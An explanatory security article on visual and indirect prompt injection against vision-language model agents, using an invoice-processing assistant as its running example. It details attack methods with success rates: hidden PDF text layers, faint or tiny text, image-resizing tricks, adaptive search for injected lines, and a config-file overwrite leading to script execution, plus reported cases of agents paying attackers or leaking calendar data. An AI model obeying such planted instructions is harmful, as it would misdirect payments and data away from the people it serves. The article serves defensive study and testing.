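# Security architecture for AI workflows that retrieve external images and documents

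## What happens when a workflow fetches an image or document?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes both images and text as input and produces text. Organisations use VLMs to read material that older software handled badly, such as scanned invoices, photographed receipts, screenshots and web pages whose meaning depends on their layout. Many organisations now also let the model act on what it reads by running it as an agent, in a loop where it can request actions outside the conversation, such as sending an email or writing a file. The model only writes these requests, which are known as tool calls. A surrounding program, the harness, assembles the model's input, carries out the tool calls and enforces any limits the organisation has set.

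Outsiders create much of the content these workflows process, which is a security problem because that content can change what the workflows do. A security architecture defines what input the model may receive, what actions its output may trigger, and which checks apply between the input and those actions.

A finance department might use an accounts-payable assistant that receives suppliers' invoices by email. For each invoice, the assistant finds the matching pages in a collection of scanned contracts, opens the supplier's website if a detail needs checking, drafts the payment and sends any necessary emails. Suppose a clerk asks it to check the new invoices against their contracts and prepare the payments. An outsider controls every pixel of one attachment, a scanned invoice for 4,800 euros.

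The contract lookup uses multimodal retrieval-augmented generation (multimodal RAG). Software searches a collection of images and text for items that resemble the question and adds the best matches to the model's input, so that the model can answer from them. This assistant's retrieval points, where it takes in content from outside the clerk's instruction, are the mailbox, the contract collection and the web. Content is untrusted if someone other than the user or the operator could have written or altered it. The emailed invoice is therefore untrusted, and so are the many pages in the contract collection that suppliers wrote, even though the collection looks like the company's own property.

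### From file to tokens

The harness first has to send the invoice to the model, usually through a provider's programming interface. OpenAI's guide to image inputs lists three ways to do this: a web address, the encoded file inside the request, or the identifier of a file uploaded earlier. Anthropic's *PDF support*, a developer documentation page for the Claude models, lists the same three. If the harness sends only a web address, the provider fetches the file, and the company may never hold a copy of what the model received.

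Software then decodes the file, unpacking a compressed format such as JPEG into a grid of pixels. OpenAI's models do not process an image's original file name or metadata, according to the same guide. An instruction hidden in a photograph's caption field therefore does not reach the model unless the harness copies that field into the prompt.

Anthropic's system converts each page of a PDF into an image, extracts the page's text, and gives the model both. OpenAI's *File inputs* explains that OpenAI does the same for PDFs on its vision-capable models but extracts only text from Word files and slides. The model thus receives two versions of a PDF, and they can differ. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave an algebra quiz to two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, and asked for worked answers. In one variant of the quiz PDF, the text layer contained an extra problem that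 did not appear on the rendered page. Both assistants solved it, although they had recognised that something about the document was odd. This was a small, informal demonstration with a harmless payload, but an accounts clerk who approves an invoice by looking at it would likewise not see hidden text that the model reads.

A plain image has no text layer, though a harness may run text-recognition software on it and add the result to the prompt. The image's size matters more. Models process input in units called tokens, and providers limit how many tokens one image may use. Suppose the 4,800-euro invoice is an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch, or 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* works through a page of this size. Claude uses one token for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels, so the page needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 tokens. The standard resolution tier allows 1,568,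 so the system shrinks the page to 924 by 1,307 pixels, which needs 33 × 47 = 1,551 tokens.

Anthropic's high-resolution tier, which allows 4,784 tokens, would accept the scan without shrinking it. So would OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its "high" detail setting, which allows 2,500 patches of 32 by 32 pixels; this page needs 34 × 48 = 1,632. Google's *Vision understanding* describes a budget that the developer sets, from 70 to 1,120 tokens per image, with smaller budgets shrinking the image further. The same invoice can therefore reach three models as three different images, any of which may differ from what the clerk sees on her screen. For PDFs, the company cannot fix the image size in advance, because Anthropic renders the pages at dimensions the customer does not control. The visual layer is everything that happens between fetching the file and the model reading it (rendering, resizing, text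 extraction and encoding).

The last part of that layer turns pixels into something a language model can process. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes the arrangement in PaliGemma 2, a widely used open model. An image encoder called SigLIP converts the picture into lists of numbers and projects them into the same space as the language model's text tokens. The system then joins the image tokens to the text tokens and passes the whole sequence to the language model, Gemma 2. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, write the design of two similar models as a formula, here slightly simplified:

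$$y = \theta_{dec}\big(\theta_{emb}(x^T) \,\|\, \phi_{enc}(x^I)\big)$$

Here $x^T$ is the text and $x^I$ is the image. The function $\theta_{emb}$ turns the text into vectors, and $\phi_{enc}$ does the same for the image. The bars join the two sequences end to end, and $\theta_{dec}$ is the part of the language model that produces the output $y$. In the accounts-payable case, $x^T$ holds the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the descriptions of the tools and the clerk's request. $x^I$ is the stranger's invoice, and no term in the formula records who wrote each part of the input.

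The model generates its answer from the joined sequence one token at a time and can produce any answer its vocabulary allows, whereas an older image classifier could only pick from its designer's list of labels. NVIDIA illustrated this with a picture of a red traffic light and a fixed question, whether to stop or go. Its researchers, who had full access to PaliGemma 2, adjusted the pixels until the model answered "go", in fewer than twenty rounds. They then used the same method to make it answer "eject", which the question had not offered.

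Some outputs are tool calls. If the model writes the name of a payment tool with a payee, an account number and an amount, in the format the harness expects, the harness runs the call. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) notes that one spelling mistake in the function's name or arguments can make the call fail, and that describing a call or writing it as Python code does not launch an action. When a call does run, its result goes back into the input for the next round. If the assistant opens a supplier's web page, the page then sits in the same sequence as the invoice and the clerk's request.

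### Why the model has no boundary between data and instructions

SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly thirty years old, exploits this kind of confusion between instructions and data. Someone types database commands into a web form, and a careless program runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the typed text to the database separately from the command, so the database never interprets the text as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no such separation. A model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and it makes no inherent distinction between those that state the task and those that carry the material.

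Developers train models to rank instructions by their source. OpenAI's (2025) Model Spec, its published rulebook for model behaviour, gives every instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi approvingly quotes a rule from the Spec's first version that requires models, by default, to treat any instructions inside images, attachments and tool outputs as information. If models always obeyed that rule, the outsider's invoice would be harmless. But OpenAI says the ranking is itself something the model is instructed to follow. The ranking changes how likely the model is to obey the invoice, but no separate mechanism enforces it.

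Image tokens come from a separate encoder, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that they do not resemble the tokens of the equivalent text. A model may well have learned to give them less authority, which Chen and colleagues suggest is one reason why commands written on pictures often fail. Some may still succeed, and an attacker can search for images that work.

David C prefers the term "inherently confusable deputy". In older security writing, a confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone without them manages to steer. The outsider cannot draft payments, but the accounts-payable assistant can, so the outsider needs the assistant to do it. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this inside the model, though he argues from how present models work and does not prove it. He advises putting ordinary, deterministic software around the model to limit what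 it can do, and this advice does not depend on a full fix being impossible. Some designs, for instance, split the work between a quarantined model that reads untrusted content and has no tools, and a privileged model that has the tools and never reads such content.

### Direct, indirect and visual prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the hostile instruction into the chat. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a user who tells the model it is now in debug mode and asks for its hidden rules.

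In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (February 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for planting instructions in content that a model will later retrieve, so that someone other than the user is prompting it. They demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications. Text hidden from the reader on a web page was enough to steer the Bing assistant in the browser's sidebar. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it. A study of 196,682 résumés found hidden instructions in roughly 1% of them, according to Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*.

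An indirect injection carried by an image or a rendered page is a visual prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues had already constructed one example with the prompt inside an image. In July 2023 Bagdasaryan and colleagues took up images and sounds in earnest. They first tried the obvious method, writing the instruction on the picture, and it did not work on either of the models they tested, LLaVA and PandaGPT. So they computed a change to the pixels instead. Starting from an ordinary image, they searched for a perturbation $\delta$ that made the model's output as close as possible to a chosen text $y^*$:

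$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(\theta_{dec}(\theta_{emb}(x^T) \,\|\, \phi_{enc}(x^I + \delta)),\; y^*\big)$$

where $L$ measures the gap between the output and $y^*$. If $y^*$ contained an instruction, the model's first reply repeated it, the reply entered the conversation history, and the model went on following it in later turns while still answering questions about the picture correctly. The search needed full access to the model's internals, and the paper offers worked examples on two small open models with no success rates. It showed that the thing could happen.

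The situation has since reversed, probably because models have become much better at reading. Chen and colleagues found in 2026 that pixel changes computed on open models rarely worked on commercial ones. But a single legible line at the top of a document image, revised repeatedly in response to the target's replies, made GPT-5.5 issue the attacker's exact tool call in 47 of 100 test tasks. An attack revised repeatedly against the model or defence under test is called an adaptive attack.

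### What the outsider controls, and wants

Chen and colleagues also describe what the attacker can and cannot do, and their description fits the invoice example well. The outsider writes the file but has no access to the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the harness's rules, the chat history or the clerk's request. However, the outsider can send test images to the same model and study the replies.

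An attacker may succeed without knowing the clerk's exact words. Accounts departments ask much the same thing about every invoice, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues got round the problem by preparing their images against a set of plausible questions. Chen and colleagues tried their injections on different documents with different questions, and many still worked.

By their definition, an attack succeeds only when the model carries out a separate task that the attacker specified, not when its answer merely becomes vaguer or clumsier. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal, so readers need to know the goal to interpret the rate. Getting an assistant to misreport an invoice is a less exacting goal than getting it to produce a payment call with every digit of the account number right, and the same image could have very different ASRs for the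 two.

The outsider with the 4,800-euro invoice might want any of three things. The one that looks mildest is a false answer, where the assistant tells the clerk that the bank details match the contract when they do not, and the clerk pays the invoice. Infostart's *Rejtett parancsokkal is vezérelhető a mesterséges intelligencia, és súlyosak a következmények* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives nearly the same example: an instruction to a company's assistant not to mention a changed account number. This attack requires no tool call, so limits on tools would not catch it.

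An attacker may also aim to steal data, since the assistant can read other suppliers' contracts and prices and can send email. Infostart also describes EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that one crafted email could lead to a leak of company information without the victim clicking on anything. The email had no effect until the user asked Copilot a question to which it seemed relevant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants.

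The outsider may instead want the assistant to act. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a real website, made to look like software documentation, with hidden text telling coding agents to buy a three-dollar licence key from the attacker. The security firm Zscaler tested its own agent on the site with 26 different models, and four of them paid. The instructions were text in a web page, and a sandbox does not check whether a payment is legitimate. For the accounts-payable assistant, the equivalent would be a drafted payment of 4,800 euros to an account that the supplier never opened. Whether any money then moves depends on what the harness does with a draft.

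## What can the visual layer read, and what can it set in motion?

An organisation can answer both questions for its own workflow by drawing up a capability map, a table with one row for each file type the workflow accepts. Three columns record what a person sees when they open the file, what a text scanner extracts from it, and what the model receives. A fourth column records what can happen after the model reads the file: an answer, a stored record, a search query, generated code or a tool call.

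The map separates the three views because different safeguards depend on them. The clerk approves an invoice by looking at the page, while a filter that searches for suspicious instructions checks only the text it can extract. An attacker therefore wants content to reach the model undetected by either.

### PDFs with two versions of the text

Howard's algebra quiz had an extra problem in its text layer. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) systematically searches the PDF standard for places where the rendered page and the extracted text can differ, and confirms 25. The weakness is older than language models. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) traces it to PDF Mirage, an earlier attack that showed people one text and online services another.

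A PDF stores its text as character codes. The font holds a drawing for each code, and a separate table gives the letter that software should report when someone copies or searches the text. The standard does not require the drawing and the table to agree. A file can therefore show a reader one account number and give text-extraction software another, and a filter that looks for hidden text will find none. This trick worked on 13 of the 16 PDF programs that Liu and Ming tested. Other attacks scramble the reading order of columns or exploit fonts with missing information. Many just hide text, and *PhantomLint* (2025) lists the usual methods: white text on a white background, tiny type, text underneath a picture, and text outside the visible area of the page.

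Liu and Ming then sent test documents to seven commercial AI services. They counted a service as exposed to a gap if the model presented the planted text as part of the document in at least one of ten calls. Gemini 3 was exposed to 12 of the 25 gaps and GPT-5.4 to 21, with the other five services in between. That threshold is low, but in the question-answering tests, 96 of the 100 successful combinations of gap and service worked at least eight times in ten. When the researchers removed the tricks and left the visible pages unchanged, none of 1,260 runs produced the planted text.

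The planted text contained false facts but no commands, so the results are most relevant to the outsider who wants the assistant to misreport the bank details. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was exposed to 15 of the gaps, even though Anthropic supplies the page image alongside the text, which might let a model catch the lie by comparing the two.

The length of a document can also change what the model receives. Gemini's web chat resisted all 25 gaps in documents of one, 40 and 80 pages, but was exposed to 21 in a 120-page document with the attack on the last page. Liu and Ming think the service switches from page images to extracted text without telling the user, possibly to save money. Anthropic's *What kinds of documents can I upload to Claude?* describes a similar switch for Claude, which reads text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages but only text in those of 101 to 1,000. An outsider can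 pad the invoice with terms and conditions so that the model receives only its text.

### Faint, skewed and tiny text

With a plain image, the three views differ only in how well each reader makes out the letters. Tang and Shin (2026) measured this for models in *Hawkeye* by rendering 50 pages of eye-chart letters at decreasing sizes. Most of the commercial models kept at least 90% character accuracy down to letters about 5 pixels tall. At 4 pixels, GPT-6 Astra's accuracy was 27% and GPT-5's was 11%. In blurry video frames of household objects, accuracy began to fall at a much larger size, around 20 pixels. The models saw each image only once, so an agent that can crop and enlarge may do better.

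The standard resolution tier shrinks the 4,800-euro invoice to a height of 1,307 pixels. At that resolution, 5 pixels on an A4 page cover about 1.1 millimetres, roughly the height of capitals in 4.5-point type. If the scan is clean, the model can probably read a line that small, but the clerk would overlook it with the whole page fitted to her screen.

Conventional text-recognition software is much worse at reading degraded images. Tang and Shin scored word overlap with the true text on a scale from 0 to 1. On sharp frames, Google's text-recognition service scored 0.82, close to the 0.89 of their own small model. Across all frames, including blurred ones, the widely used programs EasyOCR and Tesseract scored only 0.30 and 0.16, while the small model scored 0.73. They had trained that model on similar footage, but GPT-6 Astra, a general model, scored 0.72 on a slightly larger test set. A scanner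 can therefore miss blurred text that the model is still able to read.

DeepKeep, a company that sells AI security products, makes a similar claim about skewed text in a July 2026 press release announcing a vulnerability it calls InkJect (DeepKeep, 2026). The attacker puts an image with hidden instructions in a public code repository, and the model fetches the image when a developer asks for a feature and refers to that repository. In one test, the developer asked for a basic information page, and the model also built a member login system with administrator credentials for the attacker. According to DeepKeep, distorting the text's perspective was enough to defeat scanners based on text recognition, and white text on a white background also got past security scanning.

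DeepKeep's announcement names four susceptible models: GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. It reports that success rates varied between them but doesn't give the rates, the number of trials or the names of the scanners, so readers can't tell whether the login system appeared in most runs or in one. Pure white letters on a pure white background would be unreadable in a flat image, so the white-on-white text must have been slightly off-white, or the file must have had a text layer. DeepKeep also claims that academics have published little more than a single paper on this kind of attack, which is wrong, as the work of Bagdasaryan and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues shows. Still, the basic mechanism is plausible and agrees with what Tang and Shin measured.

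A person who noticed faint, tiny type on an invoice would be suspicious of it, but a vision-language model may miss that cue. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) evaluated fifteen such models and found that they read words well but are poor at perceiving how the text is presented. A model does not necessarily obey the text it reads, and the text's position, size and contrast affect the attack success rate.

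*Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) found that VLMs failed to read distorted Chinese characters and overlapping English words that people read easily. An assistant might likewise fail to read "cancelled" stamped across other print on an invoice.

### File names, metadata and pictures without words

The clerk sees an attachment's file name but rarely opens the fields that record its title, author or caption. Whether the model sees any of these depends mostly on the harness. For instance, a harness that lists attachments in the prompt passes on their names, which the sender chose, as ordinary text. Document loaders can pass on a PDF's title field in the same way. Liu and Ming list metadata among the carriers that earlier attacks on document systems used.

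A picture can also convey an instruction without text, as in a picture puzzle. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* calls this semantic prompt injection. A model given images of a printer, a person waving and a globe wrote a program that prints "Hello, world". A cat next to a document became `cat`, the Unix command that displays a file, and a trash can next to a document became an instruction to delete the file. A filter that relies on text recognition has nothing to check in such images.

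NVIDIA attributes the effect to models that process image and text tokens together from the earliest layers, and to training that rewards solving visual puzzles. It showed demonstrations but gave no success rates. The method seems badly suited to stealing money through the accounts-payable assistant, because a payment call needs an exact account number, which is hard to convey with a row of icons. The icons would have less to convey if the tool needed few exact details, such as one that deletes or forwards the current document.

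### Resizing

Resizing can produce a different picture from the same file, and a toy case shows how. Suppose software shrinks an image of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels to 500 by 500 by nearest-neighbour sampling. It keeps one pixel from every block of four by four and discards the other fifteen:

$$I_{small}(i,j) = I(4i,\,4j)$$

Downscaling keeps 250,000 of the four million pixels. An attacker who knows which ones can write a word on a white image by blackening only the kept pixels along its strokes. In the small image, the strokes are solid black. In the full image, each block along a stroke has one black pixel and fifteen white ones, so its average brightness is 15/16 of white, or 239 on a scale from 0 to 255. A person sees a pale grey tint at most, and a busy background would hide it.

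The same method can also hide text from the model. If the attacker blackens only the fifteen discarded pixels in each block, a person sees nearly black letters but the model receives a blank white image.

Most software blends neighbouring pixels instead of discarding them, which makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. In bicubic resizing, a common method, each new pixel is a weighted average of the sixteen original pixels around it. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes adjusting the most heavily weighted pixels in the dark areas of a picture. When the software shrank the picture, those areas turned red and black text appeared against them.

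Their main demonstration used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, connected to the automation service Zapier. The user uploaded a harmless-looking image. The shrunken version contained instructions, and the assistant sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address without asking, because the default configuration for the Zapier connection approved every tool call. The researchers also succeeded against Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, the Genspark agent and Vertex AI Studio, which kept displaying the full-size image. They published no success rates. To attack each system, they first had to identify its resizing method by sending checkerboards, concentric circles and similar patterns and studying the distortions.

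How much this threatens a workflow depends on how far the workflow shrinks its images. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) generated 300 textured pictures, such as foliage and woven fabric, with instructions worked into the pattern. They counted an attack as successful if a model did not report the text at 512 by 512 pixels but did report it after the image was shrunk, whether or not it followed the instructions. The averages below are for four commercial models.

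| Picture shrunk from 512 pixels to | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128 pixels | 17.68% |
| 224 pixels | 6.85% |
| 336 pixels | 5.60% |

The invoice shrinks by a factor of only 1.16, less than in the mildest of these tests. But the outsider chooses the size of the file, and an A4 page scanned at about 450 dots per inch would have to shrink by a factor of four to fit the same token budget, as in the toy case. Trail of Bits therefore advises against downscaling at all and recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads. Attackers also do better when they can study the replies. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports 84.5% success across various scaling factors for images revised in response to the target's feedback, against 32.1% for fixed ones.

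Choosing a better resizing method is not a reliable fix. Averaging all sixteen pixels in each block would defeat the toy attack, because the model would receive the same pale grey that the clerk sees. But in a separate test, the textured pictures of Zhao and colleagues succeeded 67% of the time with this kind of averaging and 68% without it, because their text lies in broad patches of light and dark, which survive averaging.

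In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) separated the two scales by drawing one text in sharp outlines over another in soft shading. People could read both. At 512 pixels, six commercial models generally read the outlined text but almost never read all of the shaded text. At 64 pixels, they could read only the shaded text.

The reverse trick survives blending too. Common resizing programs store their blending weights as whole numbers, which makes the operation, before its final rounding, an exact linear map $K$. Two images $x_0$ and $x_1$ then come out identical whenever

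$$K(x_1 - x_0) = 0$$

In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) used this to build pairs of visibly different images for which the same question has opposite correct answers. The two images in each pair reached the model as bit-for-bit identical data, so no further reasoning could tell them apart. Their method can produce such pairs for 17 of the 20 resizing configurations they examined. If the clerk and the assistant disagree about what is on a page, the assistant may never have received the disputed part.

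### From a reading to an action

The map lists consequences in a separate column because an agent can read an instruction without acting on it. Zhao and colleagues tested two agents on web pages containing their textured pictures. The agent running on Gemini 3 Flash noticed the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases but took a relevant harmful action in only 4.00%, against a baseline of 2.33%. The GPT-4o agent noticed the instruction in 30.33% of cases and took a relevant harmful action in 3.67%, against a baseline of 1.67%. If each agent saw all 300 pictures, harmful actions by the Gemini agent rose from 7 cases to 12. This is weak evidence of danger, but the risk shouldn't be dismissed, because Chen and colleagues had much more success against GPT-5.5 with a visible line of text.

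For the accounts-payable assistant, the obvious outputs are an answer to the clerk, a payment draft and an email. The search query is easier to overlook, but the assistant uses details from the invoice to look up the contract, so whoever writes the invoice influences which contract page the invoice is compared with. A stored record can also do harm later. If the assistant copies a bank account number into the supplier's file, the next person to open that file will assume the number is the company's own data. This assistant writes no code, but in a coding workflow the main output would be generated code, as in DeepKeep's login system.

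A first version of the map might look like this, assuming that the harness sends PDFs through Anthropic's programming interface.

| Content | What the clerk sees | What a text scanner extracts | What the model receives | What it can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice as PDF | The rendered page | The text layer, which may differ from the page | Page images and the text layer | Answer, contract search, supplier record, payment draft, email |
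| Invoice as scan or photo | The picture at screen size | Sharp, straight text; much less if blurred or skewed | A picture, possibly shrunk, with small print still legible | The same as for a PDF |
| Contract pages from the collection | Nothing, unless she opens them | Text extracted when the page was added | The best-matching pages | Answer, and the bank details used to check the invoice |
| Supplier's website | Nothing, unless she visits it | The page's text, including hidden text | Text, a screenshot or both, depending on the harness | Answer, further page visits, email |
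| Email text and file names | The message and the names | The message and the names | Whatever the harness copies into the prompt | Answer, contract search, reply |

The last column comes from the harness's configuration. The harness's owner lists every tool the model can call and every place the model's output goes, then confirms each entry with a harmless test file and a test account.

### Measuring the cells

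The entries for the three views are guesses until someone tests them with marked files. The tester puts a different random code in every place where text could travel: the visible page, the text layer alone, the title field, the file name, and a series of lines in ever smaller and fainter type. The tester then sends the file through the real workflow and asks the model to list every code it finds. The tester also runs the file through the company's scanner and has a clerk look at it on her usual screen at her usual zoom.

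The codes should be random because models can guess ordinary words. A model that outputs "Invoice number" may have seen only "Invoice numb" and guessed the last two letters. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, changed individual characters in printed Greek and Arabic texts and asked five VLMs to transcribe them. All five strayed further from the displayed text than conventional recognition software did.

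Asking for a list can miss some hidden text. Kimi K2.6, one of the services Liu and Ming tested, largely suppressed hidden paragraphs but usually let through a few hidden characters attached to a visible reference number. Some test files should therefore put the code inside a field such as the account number, and the tester should ask an everyday question about that field. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) suggests checking whether the software crops images by placing short strings within a few pixels of each edge and asking the model which ones it can see. Test images should also vary in size. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) describes how a one-pixel difference in height or width can change the number of tokens or tiles that a model's software gives to an image.

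One trial per file is too few. If a code fails to appear in ten independent trials, its true rate of appearance could still be as high as about 28%, by the usual 95% interval. Because the assistant reads the text layer on every invoice, the code could still appear often.

The map goes out of date whenever the software between the file and the model changes, and the model's name does not reliably show when that happens. Liu and Ming found the same 15 gaps in three Claude models of very different ability, which suggests that the models shared the same document-processing software. GPT-5.4 was exposed to 21 gaps through OpenAI's own interface but 17 through Microsoft's Azure cloud, and GPT-5.5, the next version, was exposed to 18. The company should therefore repeat the tests after any change of model version, hosting service, detail setting or document library, and whenever the workflow starts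 to accept longer documents or a new file type. It should also run the same files on a fixed schedule, because providers can change their processing without announcing it.

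## How reliably can text in an image override the user's task?

The best commercial models usually ignore an instruction planted in an image on the first attempt, but an attacker who can keep trying succeeds much more often. Chen and colleagues succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 47 of 100 tasks, using up to 1,600 attempts per task. One fixed line of text succeeded in only 6 of the 100.

An attacker can write an instruction on the image as readable text, or use an open model to compute pixel changes that may also work on the target model. Some attackers also control text that reaches the model separately, such as the email an invoice is attached to, and combine it with the image. Published success rates for these attacks range from 0% to 100%, largely because researchers gave their attackers different abilities and goals.

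### Why a wrong caption is easier than a payment

Many early tests gave the model no task, or only a vague one such as describing the picture. They therefore didn't test whether a planted instruction could override a specific request, such as the clerk's request to check an invoice against a contract.

An agent seems more likely to follow an attacker's instructions in an image when the attacker's task resembles the user's. In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) showed malicious emails to an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent attempted the malicious task in 96.67% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to the emails, but in only 16.67% when the user had asked for a summary. Replying already involves writing and sending messages, so sending one more looks consistent with the user's request.

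Chen and colleagues' tool-call test was harder for the attacker in this respect. Their users only asked questions about a document, and the system prompt instructed the model to call the tool only if the user's request explicitly required it. The accounts-payable clerk has asked for a payment, so a payment call would be expected and the outsider would only have to change the account number. The 47% may therefore understate the risk to her assistant.

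The attacker's goal matters as well, since a caption can be wrong in countless ways but one mistake can spoil a tool call. Suppose a payment call takes 40 tokens, and the image makes the model 97% likely to write each correct token, given the correct ones before it. The chance that the whole call comes out right is

$$0.97^{40} \approx 0.30$$

whereas a one-token answer would come out right 97% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they show why an image that reliably nudges a model's answer may rarely trigger a payment.

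### Repeat-After-Me

Most earlier attacks with readable text tried to make the model abandon the user's task. Chen and colleagues' Repeat-After-Me attack instead shows the model the output the attacker wants and asks it to start its reply with that output. The model can still answer the user's question afterwards, so the attacker's request conflicts less with the user's. If the attacker wants the model to reveal a secret, the image contains only the start of a sentence that the secret would complete.

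The researchers tested attacks with two goals on 100 images from DocVQA, a public collection of document images with questions about them. The first goal was to make the model call a tool, with a different target tool for each task. The attack succeeded only if the model called that tool with the exact arguments in its native format. The second goal was to extract private data. The system prompt contained a fictional person's details and an instruction not to reveal them, and the attack succeeded if the reply contained the detail the attacker wanted.

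A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran the search. In each round, it wrote 32 versions of the line, and the researchers' software placed each one at the top of the image and sent the image to the target. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the replies from 1 to 10, and the best version became the starting point for the next round. The search stopped at the first success or after 50 rounds (1,600 queries). The researchers also kept a library of successful wordings and reused them in later attacks.

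| Attack | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call, goal described in ordinary language | 0% | 9% | 18% |
| Tool call, desired output written out | 4% | 6% | 32% |
| The same, with wordings from the library | 6% | 6% | 75% |
| The same, with the full search | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Private data, with the full search | 90% | 99% | 99% |

The 47% is the share of tasks for which the search found at least one image that worked, not the chance that a given malicious invoice succeeds. With 100 tasks, its margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. Successful searches took a median of one round for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12 rounds (roughly 380 queries) for GPT-5.5, and 17 rounds (roughly 540 queries) for Claude Opus 4.7. The company under attack might never see those queries, because the attacker can run them from a private account with the same model.

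The private-data rates are higher, probably because any reply that contains the secret counts as a success. However, the secret helps the attacker only if the reply reaches them. The accounts-payable assistant replies to the clerk, so the attacker would also need the assistant to send an email.

Pixel changes computed on other models rarely worked. Chen and colleagues tried two published methods, ARE and CoTTA. ARE never succeeded, and CoTTA reached at most 1% for private data and 10% for tool calls. Both methods work only on small, fixed-size images, which might have explained the poor results, so the researchers built a stronger version using three open models and larger images. It scored 0% on every target. They suspect that these attacks fail because they require an exact output. A model with a vocabulary of $N$ tokens can write $N^L$ different outputs of length $L$, and small differences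 between models are enough to introduce an error into a long string.

### When the attacker can't rehearse on the real thing

In the main test, the search used the same question and system prompt as the final attack. An outside attacker would have to guess both. Chen and colleagues therefore put the finished lines on other documents and asked different questions. The tool-call rate fell from 47% to 30% on GPT-5.5 and from 85% to 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

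The paper also tests an attacker who doesn't know which model the company uses. Images prepared against Claude Opus 4.7 made GPT-5.5 issue the target call in 20% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 39%. The paper describes the Gemini result as 46% of the images that had worked on Claude, but 46% is 39% divided by 85%, the success rate of direct attacks on Gemini. The 20% and 39% rates are therefore safer to use.

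The look of the line mattered a great deal for two of the three models.

| Tool-call rate with the line placed or styled as follows | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the image, fitted to its width, highest contrast | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Centre | 18% | 0% | 63% |
| Left side | 1% | 14% | 36% |
| Right side | 7% | 6% | 45% |
| Top, in 8-pixel type | 7% | 5% | 76% |
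| Top, with almost no contrast | 0% | 0% | 77% |

Judging by Tang and Shin's results, Claude and GPT-5.5 could probably read much of the 8-pixel type, but they still didn't act on it. With these two models, the lines that most reliably override the task are also the ones a clerk is most likely to notice. This isn't true of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experiments varied one feature at a time, so an attacker who searched anew for faint or tiny text that works might do better than the table suggests.

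Chen and colleagues always put the image in the user's message and didn't test images returned by a tool call. They expect the attack to work less well through tool calls, because developers train models to give tool results less authority than users. The study therefore tested the equivalent of a harness that attaches the invoice to the clerk's request, not one that fetches it through a mailbox tool. None of the seven simple defences the researchers tried brought the attack's success rate close to zero on all three models.

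### Adding text to the image

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people can connect to chat services such as Discord. Its system prompt forbids the model from following instructions in outside data, and its harness wraps messages from strangers in further warnings. Chen and colleagues simulated this setup and played a stranger in a public channel who could send a message and an image.

Each of the 100 target tool calls overwrote one of the agent's own configuration files. OpenClaw loads these files into the system prompt each time it starts. An attacker who adds a sentence to one of them, for instance to say that the owner has already approved certain downloads, goes from influencing the least trusted part of the model's input to influencing the most trusted. The change stays until someone finds it. The attack counted as a success only if the model made the exact call and wrote nothing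 else, since any other message might alert people in the channel.

| Target | Text alone | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 100% |

The text-only attack was reasonably strong, since it came from its own long search with Claude Opus 4.6. For the combined attack, the researchers fixed a simple message that made the content after it look as if it came from the agent's owner, then searched for an image to go with it. In a single demonstration, they tried one resulting message and image on a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent overwrote the file and, after a follow-up message, downloaded and ran the attacker's script, so the test covered the full attack from image to code execution.

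GPT-5.5 did worse here than in the document test, even with several warnings in place. One likely reason is that the agent's only task came from the stranger's message, so there was no legitimate instruction competing with the image. Chen and colleagues don't report a rate for the image without the message, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

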